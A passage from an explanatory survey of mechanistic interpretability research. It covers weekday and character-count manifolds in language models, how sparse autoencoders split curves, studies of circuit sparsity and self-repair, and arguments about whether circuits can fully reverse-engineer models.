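Gupta and colleagues also asked whether the circle is continuous, so that a point between Tuesday and Wednesday represents something, perhaps a time of day. Engels and colleagues had found weak evidence for this, because "very early" and "very late" shifted each day towards its neighbours. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama 3.1 8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases about the weather produced shifts of similar size. Moving the activity halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for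 a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large change outside the weekday plane shifted the prediction by one to two hours.

Uncertainty between two days did not fill the gaps between days on the circle either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity moved from one day towards the centre of the circle, rather than around the circle towards the other day.

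The researchers then moved the activity round the circle at a constant speed in layer 2 and measured the effect in layer 28. The effect was small near each weekday and large in between, so the output changed in steps. Moving the activity in layer 28 instead made the output change more smoothly, which may be why earlier steering experiments at late layers made the circle look continuous. Part of the stepped pattern comes from the scores for the weekday names, but a weaker version remained when Gupta and colleagues excluded those names.

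This evidence favours seven separate states for the weekdays, arranged in a circle. Weekdays are an easy case for that conclusion because there are only seven, and a code for colour or temperature might behave differently. The plane still qualifies as a component, since replacing the point in it changes the day the model outputs. But drawing a curve through the seven points adds little to the explanation.

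### Counting characters in a line

The number of characters in a line can take many more values than the day of the week. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. Suppose each line holds 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The model should start a new line if the next word is "aluminum.", which needs ten characters including its space, but carry on if the next word is "tin". The model receives tokens, which aren't labeled with their length, so it has to work out the character count, the line width and the space left.

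The researchers wrapped varied prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks at the correct positions with high probability.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream activity after the first layers for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve. Six directions were needed to capture 95% of the variance among them. A simple regression on the residual stream predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so an analyst who relied on it alone would wrongly conclude that the model stores the count along one axis.

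Gurnee and colleagues first noticed the code through ten features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. Each feature is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, and the ranges grow wider as the count rises. Usually two features are active at once, and their relative strengths indicate where the count falls between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks. The researchers compare them to place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular place. Dictionaries of three different sizes produced features with similar ranges, so the division does not depend on one training run.

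To distinguish 150 counts reliably on one axis, the model would have to space them well apart, and the largest counts would need enormous activity. A separate axis for each count would take 150 dimensions. The curve is a compromise that fits the counts into six dimensions. Bending it tightly enough to fit creates ripples, so that a count resembles its neighbours, differs sharply from counts further away, and slightly resembles still more distant ones.

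### How several heads find the end of the line

An attention head compares the current token with earlier ones by multiplying their codes. If the character count and line width were each coded along a single axis, their product would not show how many characters remain in the line. A count of 42 in a line of width 50 gives 2,100, and so does a count of 21 in a line of width 100, although 8 characters remain in the first case and 79 in the second.

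When the codes lie on a curve, the head can rotate one before comparing them. In a simplified example, count and width both lie on a circle at 2 degrees per character, and the head rotates the count forward by 16 degrees. The two codes then line up exactly when 8 characters remain, whatever the width. Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar and called them boundary heads. In the residual stream, the codes for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head's weights transform them, the similarity is close to 1 for counts slightly below the width. The head then attends to the previous line break, where the model stores the width.

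A single boundary head cannot distinguish some amounts of remaining space. In the simplified example, the similarity is 0.985 both when 3 characters remain and when 13 do, because both are 5 away from the peak at 8. A second head with its peak at 16 separates the two cases, giving 0.90 for 3 characters and 0.995 for 13. Haiku uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. Each head's output varies mostly along one direction, but the sum of the outputs traces a curve in two dimensions that covers the whole range of remaining space.

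Attention heads also compute the character count jointly. Five heads in the first layer contribute most of it, and each attends to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens before spreading its attention over recent tokens. One head attends to the line break for about four tokens, which indicates a count between 5 and 20. When it no longer attends to the line break, its output indicates a count of about 40, with a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The other heads switch at different distances. The combined output of the five heads predicts the count with an R² of 0.93, and 11 heads over two layers reach 0.97.

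Each head in the first layer writes along a nearly straight line, yet the sum of their outputs is curved. Suppose there are only two heads. The first writes an amount that rises from 0 to 1 over the first 40 characters and then stays at 1, and the second does the same over the next 40 in a perpendicular direction. Counts of 20, 40, 60 and 80 then sit at (0.5, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (1, 1), so the combined path bends at 40, although neither head's output bends on its own. Without the second head, every count above 40 would be indistinguishable from 40.

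The final step compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Late in the model, the codes for these two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular directions. When the model adds the codes, a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, this boundary alone identified the correct places for line breaks with an AUC of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

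### Testing the line-break account

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the directions that hold the count and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random directions. The model's predictions became much worse mainly where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the average activity for count 42 with the average for other counts. Changing only the six directions changed whether the model started a new line before "aluminum". The two directions for remaining space gave similar results in both tests.

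Some of the counting heads, which normally attend from one line break to the previous one, also attended to @@, a marker in records of changes to computer code. If they did so in ordinary prose, the model's count should be disrupted. To test this, the researchers inserted @@ into the aluminium sentence without changing the length of the line. The marker drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings that the researchers tried had only a moderate effect. The few with a strong effect came mostly from code, and many of them also changed where the heads attended. This is good evidence for the heads' role because nobody would have chosen @@ without studying them.

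Other models have similar codes. Chaudhari, in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, trained a small transformer on line breaks and found a sudden change during training that coincided with the start of accurate predictions. The emergence of a curve for character count was the main driver of this change. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that model size alone does not determine whether a model can place line breaks.

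### Which parts of the account are components

The heads are components by the standard used so far. Each has a role that fits in a sentence, such as "attend to the last line break when about eight characters remain", and the role holds for lines of any width. The curved sum is diffuse at this stage, because each head computes its own term and the stream adds them. However, the evidence for individual heads is less direct than the evidence for the count as a whole. It comes from their weights, their attention and the @@ experiment, whereas the ablations and replacements acted on sets of directions.

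The six directions that hold the count are also a component, at a coarser level, because an experimenter can replace their content and predict the effect. It is less clear that the ten features are separate components. Each responds to a definite range of counts, but its activity indicates the count only roughly, and the model uses the whole curve when it compares the count with the line width.

"Twist" describes part of the mechanism, because it refers to what a particular head does, while "helix" and "ripple" describe only the shape of the code. The shape explains why 150 counts fit into six dimensions and why distant counts slightly resemble one another, but it would be the same whichever heads had produced it. One would not have predicted the effect of @@ from the shape alone.

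Gurnee and colleagues use the term "complexity tax" for the added complexity of describing a computation in separate features. A list of ten count features, a family of width features and all their interactions can be correct but needlessly long. The sentence "The head rotates the count by a fixed offset" replaces most of that list. The line-break computation therefore supports the weak claim for the count, because the count's simplest description is a subspace. The heads that build and compare the codes remain ordinary parts.

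The account also leaves out the MLP blocks, which affect the count about a quarter as much as the heads do. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how the model determines a single line width when earlier lines differ in length, or how it handles words that take several tokens.

### How sparse autoencoders divide a curve

The researchers found the line-break curve by starting from features and then looking for the variable that linked them. This works only if the features are recognizably related to the curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes. An autoencoder captures a manifold if a small fixed group of directions reproduces all of it. It shatters the manifold if different features cover separate stretches. In the third outcome, dilution, many features overlap and no small group is enough to reproduce the manifold.

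A sparse autoencoder can split even a circle into many features and still reconstruct it accurately. Feature activities cannot be negative, so two directions can reproduce only the wedge between them. Three directions 120 degrees apart can reproduce the whole plane with two active at a time, but the penalty on active features favors using more directions and activating only one. For a point at angle δ from the nearest direction, the error is then sin δ times the radius. The worst error is 43% of the radius with seven evenly spaced directions and 3% with a hundred.

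Bhalla and colleagues first tested the autoencoder on artificial data in which each input combined four shapes from a set of 48, including circles, spheres and helices. The autoencoder captured the shapes best when it used about four active features per input. With fewer, it split the shapes into pieces, and with more, it spread them thinly across features.

They then trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For known variables such as colour, temperature and day of the week, they added features one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved the reconstruction. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of features exceeded the number of dimensions that each manifold occupied. None of the autoencoders had captured the manifolds compactly, and the typical result was dilution. To represent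 calendar years, for example, most autoencoders used some features for the last digit, which became active once every ten years, and others for the decade.

An analyst can sometimes work out which features belong to the same manifold. Engels and colleagues grouped features with similar directions, but this can miss features that cover distant parts of the same curve, because their directions can be unrelated. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which features are active together. They fitted an Ising model, a model from the physics of magnets, which gives each pair of features a coupling. The coupling is positive if the two tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for how often each is active and for the influence of the other features. Strong couplings of either sign suggest that two features belong to the same manifold.

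In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, but similarity of direction did not. The comparison used only three features per variable, which the researchers had selected with the help of labels. Without labels, the method recovered colour, temperature and political bias, and identified a possible new manifold for imprecision in scientific measurements. Bhalla and colleagues still call this kind of reassembly a workaround, because it is unreliable when features belong to several manifolds.

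These results may also explain why steering a model with a single feature often works badly. Moving the activity along one direction soon takes it off the curve, and the model's later layers may not process it properly there.

### Why larger dictionaries may not be enough

One response would be to train larger autoencoders, though how much this helps should depend on the shape of the activity. Halving the spacing between pieces takes twice as many pieces on a curve, four times as many on a surface and 16 times as many in four dimensions. If the manifold bends, flat pieces also leave an error that depends on the curvature.

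Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for this effect in 844 published autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google. The autoencoders cover all 68 layers of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For a fixed number of active features, the researchers described the reconstruction error as

L = A n^(−α) + B,

where n is the number of features in the dictionary. The exponent α determines how quickly the error falls as the dictionary grows, and B is an error that no dictionary of this kind can remove. If α is 0.1, for example, doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by only 7%.

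They compared α at each layer with four measures of the activity's geometry, including its intrinsic dimension (the number of directions in which it varies locally) and its curvature. In both models, geometry predicted α for layers left out of the fit, but layer depth did not do so reliably. Because many other properties change from layer to layer, they also trained autoencoders on 150 artificial manifolds whose dimension and curvature they varied independently. Dimension controlled how quickly the error fell, and curvature controlled the error that remained with the largest dictionary.

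The evidence for a permanent floor in real models is weaker. Only two dictionary sizes were available at every layer, too few to distinguish a slow decline from a floor. At the few layers with more sizes, the estimated floors followed the expected order.

### Pushing the residual stream off its path

Fernando and Guitchounts follow the whole residual stream, so they do not have to choose features. They found attractor-like behaviour in the lower layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where a state pushed off its path tends to drift back towards it. In higher layers, the state does not return in the same way.

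In a related measurement on the same model, Gupta and colleagues found that a push near a weekday in layer 2 has less effect in layer 28 than the same push between two weekdays. This doesn't show that the activity returns to the path, because they pushed it at the weekday's token and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. The displacement could have persisted at the weekday's token without affecting the later one.

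If later layers returned a disturbed state to the path, an experimenter who made a single small intervention in an early layer might see no change in the output and wrongly conclude that the disturbed directions did not matter. The experiment would also not show which components corrected the state. One head might restore it, or many heads and MLP blocks might each contribute a little. To find out, the experimenter would have to repeat the intervention with different components ablated and see when the state no longer returned.

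## How sparse the computation of a language model is

A computation is sparse if it uses few of the available parts and dense if it uses most of them. The line-break computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on a few heads and a curve in six dimensions, and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small has 26 heads. Both tasks are narrow, so they are weak evidence about how much of a model an ordinary prediction uses. Three studies from 2026 measured this and seem to disagree. In one, about 200 neurons controlled a grammatical choice. In another, predictions of ordinary text depended on much of the model. In the third, the measured sparsity changed with the size of the parts. Whether the disagreement is real matters because, if language models mostly compute densely, that might be evidence for the strong claim.

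### About 200 neurons for a verb

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement. The model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and "is" to "are" after "The parent". Some sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentences per template, then tested the highest-ranked ones on 40 new pairs.

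Their measure, m, is the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. Let m(C) be its average when only the circuit C works normally and every other neuron stays at its mean activity. M is the full model, ∅ is the model with all neurons at their means, and R is everything outside the circuit. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]
completeness = [m(R) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)].

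A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because removing the circuit should eliminate the behaviour. Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4 logits and the fully ablated model has no preference. If a circuit produces a preference of 3.8 logits on its own, and removing it from the full model leaves a preference of 0.2, its faithfulness is 0.95 and its completeness is 0.05.

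Earlier work had mostly dismissed neurons as too tangled to form small circuits. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to where in the network researchers measured activity. An MLP block first computes its neurons' activities using a nonlinear function, then multiplies them by a weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons used the values after the multiplication, but circuits built from the activities before it were about 100 times smaller, as expected if the nonlinear function makes the neurons' axes special.

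The rest of the improvement came from a better way of ranking neurons, called relevance patching or RelP. It scores a neuron by

(change in its activity between the two sentences) × (change in m per unit of activity).

The second factor is a gradient, which can be misleading in a deep network because it describes only very small changes. RelP therefore calculates the gradient on a simplified copy of the model, in which attention patterns, normalization factors and the slopes of the neurons' nonlinear functions stay fixed at their values for that sentence. All tests of the resulting circuit use the original model.

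With this ranking, about 200 neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's neurons, were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A circuit of sparse-autoencoder features needs about as many units. But only neurons could be removed, and the attention heads kept running, so the 200 neurons are not the whole mechanism. The connections were much less sparse than the neurons. Exceeding 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons.

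Some of these neurons have recognizable roles. The method picked out 257 neurons for a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing or amplifying a group for the general idea of a state never changed the top answer. The researchers did not describe roles for the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably comprehensive circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

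Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found an even smaller circuit in a smaller model, reducing subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Replacing their activity with averages removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Copying their activity from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, moved the preference 83% of the way to the other verb. The head carried the subject's grammatical number along a single direction. The researchers built the circuit partly by hand and do not claim it is complete, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the number.

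### Reproducing every prediction

Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse or Dense?*, asked how much of a model is needed to reproduce its probabilities for all possible next tokens. They studied 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text of about 20 words each.

The study treated each model as a graph whose connections add vectors to the residual stream. Each attention head has one connection per pair of tokens, and each MLP block has one per token. An algorithm worked backwards from the final output, keeping each connection whose vector was large enough, measured by the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and setting the rest to zero. Fifteen thresholds gave subgraphs that ranged from nearly empty to nearly complete.

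To compare a subgraph's predictions Q with the full model's predictions P, they used the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(v) − Q(v)|,

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The distance is the share of probability that one would have to move to turn one set of predictions into the other. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

In all 13 models, this error fell on average roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew. There was no small subgraph after which adding connections stopped reducing the error. In OLMo 2 7B, subgraphs with 30% of the connections recovered little more than the most likely token.

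Kervadec and colleagues define density as the area under the curve of error against subgraph size, so error that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 gives a density of 0.5. Most text fragments had middling densities, but for some a small subgraph reproduced the model's predictions almost perfectly, and one about the history of economics had a density of 0.8. The ranking of texts by density was partly consistent across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 between pairs. Computation was denser for rare words than for common ones, and in three of five models density fell as the preceding text grew longer.

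The researchers acknowledge that a better search might find smaller subgraphs, and that setting connections to zero can push activity to values that don't normally occur in the model. Suppose a hundred connections each add about 1 to some coordinate and vary by only 0.1 with the text. If an experimenter zeroes 70 of them, the total drops from about 100 to about 30, and later layers may fail even though little information is missing. Replacing the 70 with their averages would keep the total near 100.

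Ranking connections by size is also crude, because a large vector may be the same for every text or point in a direction that does not affect later layers. Indirect evidence suggests that the search method matters a great deal. Arora and colleagues report benchmark results for the method that Kervadec's team adapted, on circuits made of heads and MLP blocks in Llama 3.1. The benchmark averages the distance from perfect faithfulness over all circuit sizes, so lower is better. The method scored 0.59 on average, compared with 0.74 for random choices and 0.08 for RelP. Kervadec's team changed the method's scoring rule because the original preserved the full predictions poorly. Their version beat random subgraphs of every size in OLMo 2 7B, but they did not compare it with RelP.

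### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

A small circuit is a more useful explanation if the model uses the same parts across examples of a task and different parts for other tasks. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested both properties in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the indirect-object task, a question about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions.

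For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked the model's parts and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the task's lists. Reuse is the share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. To measure specificity, they compared how much accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with how much it lost on average when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They did this once with whole heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with single MLP neurons, using both RelP and an older gradient method, EAP-IG.

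| Parts | Ranking method | Median reuse | Extra loss from ablating a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks therefore recur but are barely specific, and the reverse is true of circuits of neurons. These ablations set activity to zero, but the contrast remained when the researchers used averages instead.

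Some of the overlap between circuits made of large parts follows from how few MLP blocks a model has. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so a 10% circuit contains 24 parts, and nearly all of the parts EAP-IG chose were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks out of 26 share at least 22. This does not account for all of the overlap, because the Llama and Qwen circuits contained more heads than MLP blocks and were no more specific under EAP-IG. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three heads. One of these heads attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it has a general function.

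The low reuse of neurons is also weaker evidence than it looks against a task depending on the same neurons across examples. Ten percent of the neurons in these models is between 23,000 and 35,000. If a task depended on the same 200 neurons in every example and neurons of negligible importance filled the rest of each list, reuse could be below 1%. The measured 3.9% corresponds to roughly 900 to 1,400 recurring neurons, whereas random lists would share practically none across half of the examples.

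Some neurons probably differ between examples because the content differs. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B. When they ablated the 256 features that recurred across examples of the indirect-object task, the model still got every answer right. Ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the example. A head that copies names can play the same role in every sentence even if "Mary" and "John" involve different neurons. Agreement is simpler because every example requires the same choice between singular and plural.

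### How all three results can hold

The studies differ in what a circuit must preserve, which parts they removed and how they chose them.

| | Arora and colleagues | Kervadec and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must survive | Gap between two verb logits | Probabilities of all tokens | Correct top answer |
| Parts | MLP neurons | Connections of heads, MLP blocks and the residual stream | Heads and MLP blocks, or MLP neurons |
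| Ranking | Gradient (RelP) | Size of the vector | Gradient (EAP-IG or RelP) |
| Replacement | Average | Zero | Zero, repeated with averages |

Suppose a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a circuit gives them 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Both rank the same token first, so the circuit gets a perfect score if only the top token is compared. But the total variation distance between the two distributions is ½(0.4 + 0.23 + 0.17) = 0.4, which means that two-fifths of the circuit's probability would have to move to other tokens to match the model.

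A circuit can match a model's logit difference exactly and still get the top token wrong. If the model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the circuit gives them 0.1, 0.06 and 0.84, the logit difference between the first two is unchanged because their ratio is still 5 to 3. The total variation distance, however, is 0.64. Sometimes the logit difference is the stricter measure. If a model gives "is" a probability of 0.002 and "are" 0.001, a circuit that only swaps these two probabilities gets the agreement wrong, but its total variation distance from the model is just 0.001.

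Besides agreement, a model predicting a word has to get the topic, the style and the rest of the grammar right. If a prediction involved 500 such choices, each with its own 200 neurons, it would be dense even though each choice was sparse, because it would use 100,000 neurons, more than a fifth of those in Llama 3.1 8B.

The studies also looked for sparsity in different parts of the model. For a model with 32 heads per layer and a text of 20 tokens, each layer in Kervadec's graph has 640 connections from attention heads to the last token but only one from the MLP block. Removing the block's connection removes all its neurons together, so the graph cannot show whether the block's output depends on 200 neurons or all of them. Arora's team left every attention connection in place. The findings of 200 neurons and a dense graph could therefore both be true of the same model on the same sentence.

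The effect of choosing zeros or averages is harder to judge. Arora's team also tried zeros, and the neurons' activities were still the sparsest of the options they compared. Li and Subramani's main conclusions did not depend on the choice either. These results make it less likely that zeroing alone explains the dense result, but neither group tested the full distribution of predictions.

### Self-repair after ablation

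Ablation shows what a model does without a part, which may differ from what the part contributes when present. In GPT-2 small, backup heads took over when Wang and colleagues ablated the name mover heads. Tom McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between whole attention layers in 2023 and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found such self-repair in several families of models when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, and its size varied greatly between texts.

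Removing an attention head can change a model's output by less than the head contributed. Researchers have traced some of this difference to the final normalization step, which divides the residual stream by its overall size. Suppose two heads add 2 and 6 to the gap between two logits, and the stream has a size of 10. The gap after normalization is 0.8, of which the first head contributes 0.2. If removing that head shrinks the stream to a size of 8, the normalized gap becomes 6/8, or 0.75, so the removal lowers the gap by only 0.05.

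Removing a component can also change what later components do. If an MLP block normally cancels half of what a head writes, that cancellation disappears when the head is removed, so a head that adds 2 to a logit will seem to add only 1.

Backup heads cause the most trouble for lists of components. Suppose head A adds 4 to a logit gap, and head B adds 3 if A is missing and nothing otherwise. Ablating A lowers the gap by 1, ablating B does not change it, and ablating both lowers it by 4. Because of this self-repair, ablating heads one at a time understates A's contribution. A circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 1 but a completeness of 0.75, because three-quarters of the behaviour survives when A is removed. To bring completeness down to 0, the researcher has to add B to the circuit, which assigns part of the responsibility to a head that does nothing in the intact model.

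Compensation by other components seems to be a minor problem for agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviour nearly vanished when Arora's team ablated their 200 neurons, even though every other neuron and all the attention heads could still compensate. That result does not extend to other tasks, since the backup heads in GPT-2 small restored most of a behaviour.

### Several mechanisms under one task name

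Circuit studies usually average importance scores over many examples and report a single circuit for the task. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) shows that such a circuit can combine several mechanisms without becoming less faithful.

They first deliberately mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In entity binding, the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they built circuits from the top 5% of connections for each task and for an equal mixture of the two.

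| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

In the mixed circuit, 15% of the connections came only from the addition circuit, 55% came only from the entity-binding circuit, and 28% belonged to both. The scores for the mixture don't show this split, so someone who saw only those scores might conclude that the model uses one mechanism for both tasks. The mixed circuit kept less than half of the addition circuit's connections and was just as faithful on addition, so many of those connections were apparently unnecessary.

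The researchers then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote variants of each task that changed the wording, complexity or subject matter, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. They counted a transfer as failed only if the loss was larger than the variation expected from the choice of test examples. They tested 136 pairs of variants across four tasks and three models. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

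The seven complete failures are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A one-way transfer could also mean that one variant needs everything the other needs and more. The circuits can still differ greatly between variants. In Qwen2.5 7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that position but only 0.27 on the eighth. Neighbouring positions had more similar circuits, which looks more like a gradual change than a switch between two mechanisms.

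Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by their importance scores before searching for circuits. The groups cleanly separated different tasks and mostly separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, they were not consistently more informative than random groups.

A computation can look denser than it is when different examples use different mechanisms. If half the examples use one set of 100 neurons and half use a different 100, a circuit for the whole task needs 200, though no example uses more than 100. Mixing mechanisms can also lower reuse, because few parts will appear in most of the examples. Kervadec's team measured density separately for every text, so mixing cannot explain their result.

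### Density and the strong claim

A diffuse computation would produce a straight line when error is plotted against size, because each part an experimenter restores removes about the same amount of error. The thousand-unit counter would count as dense by this measure, even though a single rotating plane describes it completely, because the radius of its decoded circle grows in proportion to the number of evenly spaced units restored.

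Kervadec and colleagues suggest redundancy as another explanation. Redundancy alone should make a small subgraph sufficient, because one working copy is enough, but a search that adds the largest connections first may not find that copy. If a model had ten interchangeable routes from input to output, each with ten connections, the ten connections of any one route would be enough. But if the connections nearest the output were the largest in every route, the search would add those first, then the next layer's, and could include 90 connections without completing a single route. The computation would look dense because the search had selected connections from all ten routes.

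The density of a computation can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Yao and colleagues followed ten training runs of Pythia-410m, which learned subject-verb agreement within the first 2% of training. At that point the behaviour depended on a diffuse collection of neurons. In most runs, the number of neurons at the subject needed to control the verb then fell until about halfway through training, while accuracy changed little. In Pythia-1b, the main route also moved from two attention heads in the last layer to a different head two layers earlier. A dense mechanism is therefore not evidence that the task has no sparse solution.

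The strong claim covers every allowed choice of parts, but each density measurement uses only one. In Llama 3.1 8B, the circuit for agreement was a hundred times smaller when measured in the activities of an MLP block's neurons than in the block's outputs, on the same sentences. Kervadec's team tested whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so their result is evidence against small circuits of those parts on ordinary text. It does not show whether the same predictions would be sparse in neurons, features or larger subspaces.

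A stronger test would still measure the full distribution of predictions, as they did, but repeat the experiment in each of those bases, rank the parts using gradients, and replace removed parts with their averages instead of zeros. If the error fell in a straight line every time, a short description in terms of parts would be less likely. A plain sum of small contributions would give the same straight line, so the researchers would still have to exchange parts between runs, which is the test that the modulo-12 counter failed.

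## The argument against complete circuit reverse engineering

Complete reverse engineering would give an account of everything a network computes, in terms a person can check. The doubts about circuits raised so far suggest an argument that circuits can never provide one:

1. Some behaviours of sequence models are collective in the strong sense, with no adequate set of parts in any allowed basis.
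2. A circuit explains a behaviour only by giving separate roles to parts.
3. A complete reverse engineering has to explain every behaviour.
4. Therefore circuits cannot complete the reverse engineering of a sequence model.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and one such behaviour would establish it. If a behaviour satisfied only the weak claim, researchers could still draw its circuit with directions or subspaces as the parts, so it would not establish the conclusion.

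### Complexity and compression

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a related argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They regard neural networks as complex systems, in which countless weak nonlinear connections link a huge number of components. They see no more reason to explain a network from its smallest parts up than to forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules.

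Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that any explanation of an advanced model short enough for people to work with has to leave things out. The model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could replace them, engineers could presumably have built a much smaller model. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect short explanations to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good reason to expect a complete account to be long, but a long account can still have parts. Nobody can condense an encyclopaedia into a paragraph, but a reader can check its articles one at a time. Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. This is evidence of redundancy, and redundant components can still have clear roles.

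They recommend representation engineering instead, which looks for patterns of activity across many neurons that stand for something such as honesty, and then strengthens or weakens them. If each pattern is a direction with a role, it is a feature in the sense used so far, and the success of representation engineering would support the weak claim and count against the strong one.

Their remaining evidence is the field's track record. In March 2025 Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent. An earlier circuit study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, took months, and the components it identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Both cases show failures of particular methods for finding components, and later work has tried other methods.

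### Parts inside attention heads

Most circuit studies treat an attention head as a single part. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, instead split the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small by singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term reads the activity along one direction v, multiplies it by a strength σ, and writes the result along another direction u. The reading directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the writing directions. In GPT-2 small, the matrix that determines where a head attends has 64 terms, and the matrix that determines what the head copies has 65.

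For each of three tasks, the researchers gave every term a weight between 0 and 1. They trained these weights to keep the model's predictions close to the original ones while making the sum of the weights as small as possible.

| Task | Terms kept | Accuracy of full model | Accuracy with kept terms | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Gender of a pronoun | 3.2% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
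| Number greater than another | 4.8% | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |

A small share of the terms is nearly enough for pronouns, but the low match on the number task suggests something important is missing there.

One of the name mover heads appears to have several roles. One term separates people from actions. In a sentence about Jerry and Mary, its values were 2.87 and 2.78 for the two names, but −4.33 for "went" and −4.17 for "gave". Another term responds to names in general, often more strongly to a first mention than to a repetition. The strongest term responds almost only to the first token of the text, and similar terms occur in other heads. These labels describe what the terms respond to, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established what each term causes. The causal evidence is better for pronouns, where changing the activity along the "he" and "she"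 directions reversed the model's prediction every time.

The perpendicular directions are a further limitation, because separate mechanisms may overlap. Suppose a head contains two mechanisms. One reads v₁ and writes u₁, and the other reads v₂ and writes u₂. All four directions have length 1, and the writing directions are perpendicular, but the reading directions are not. The head's matrix is then

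u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ = ½(u₁ + u₂)(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ + ½(u₁ − u₂)(v₁ − v₂)ᵀ.

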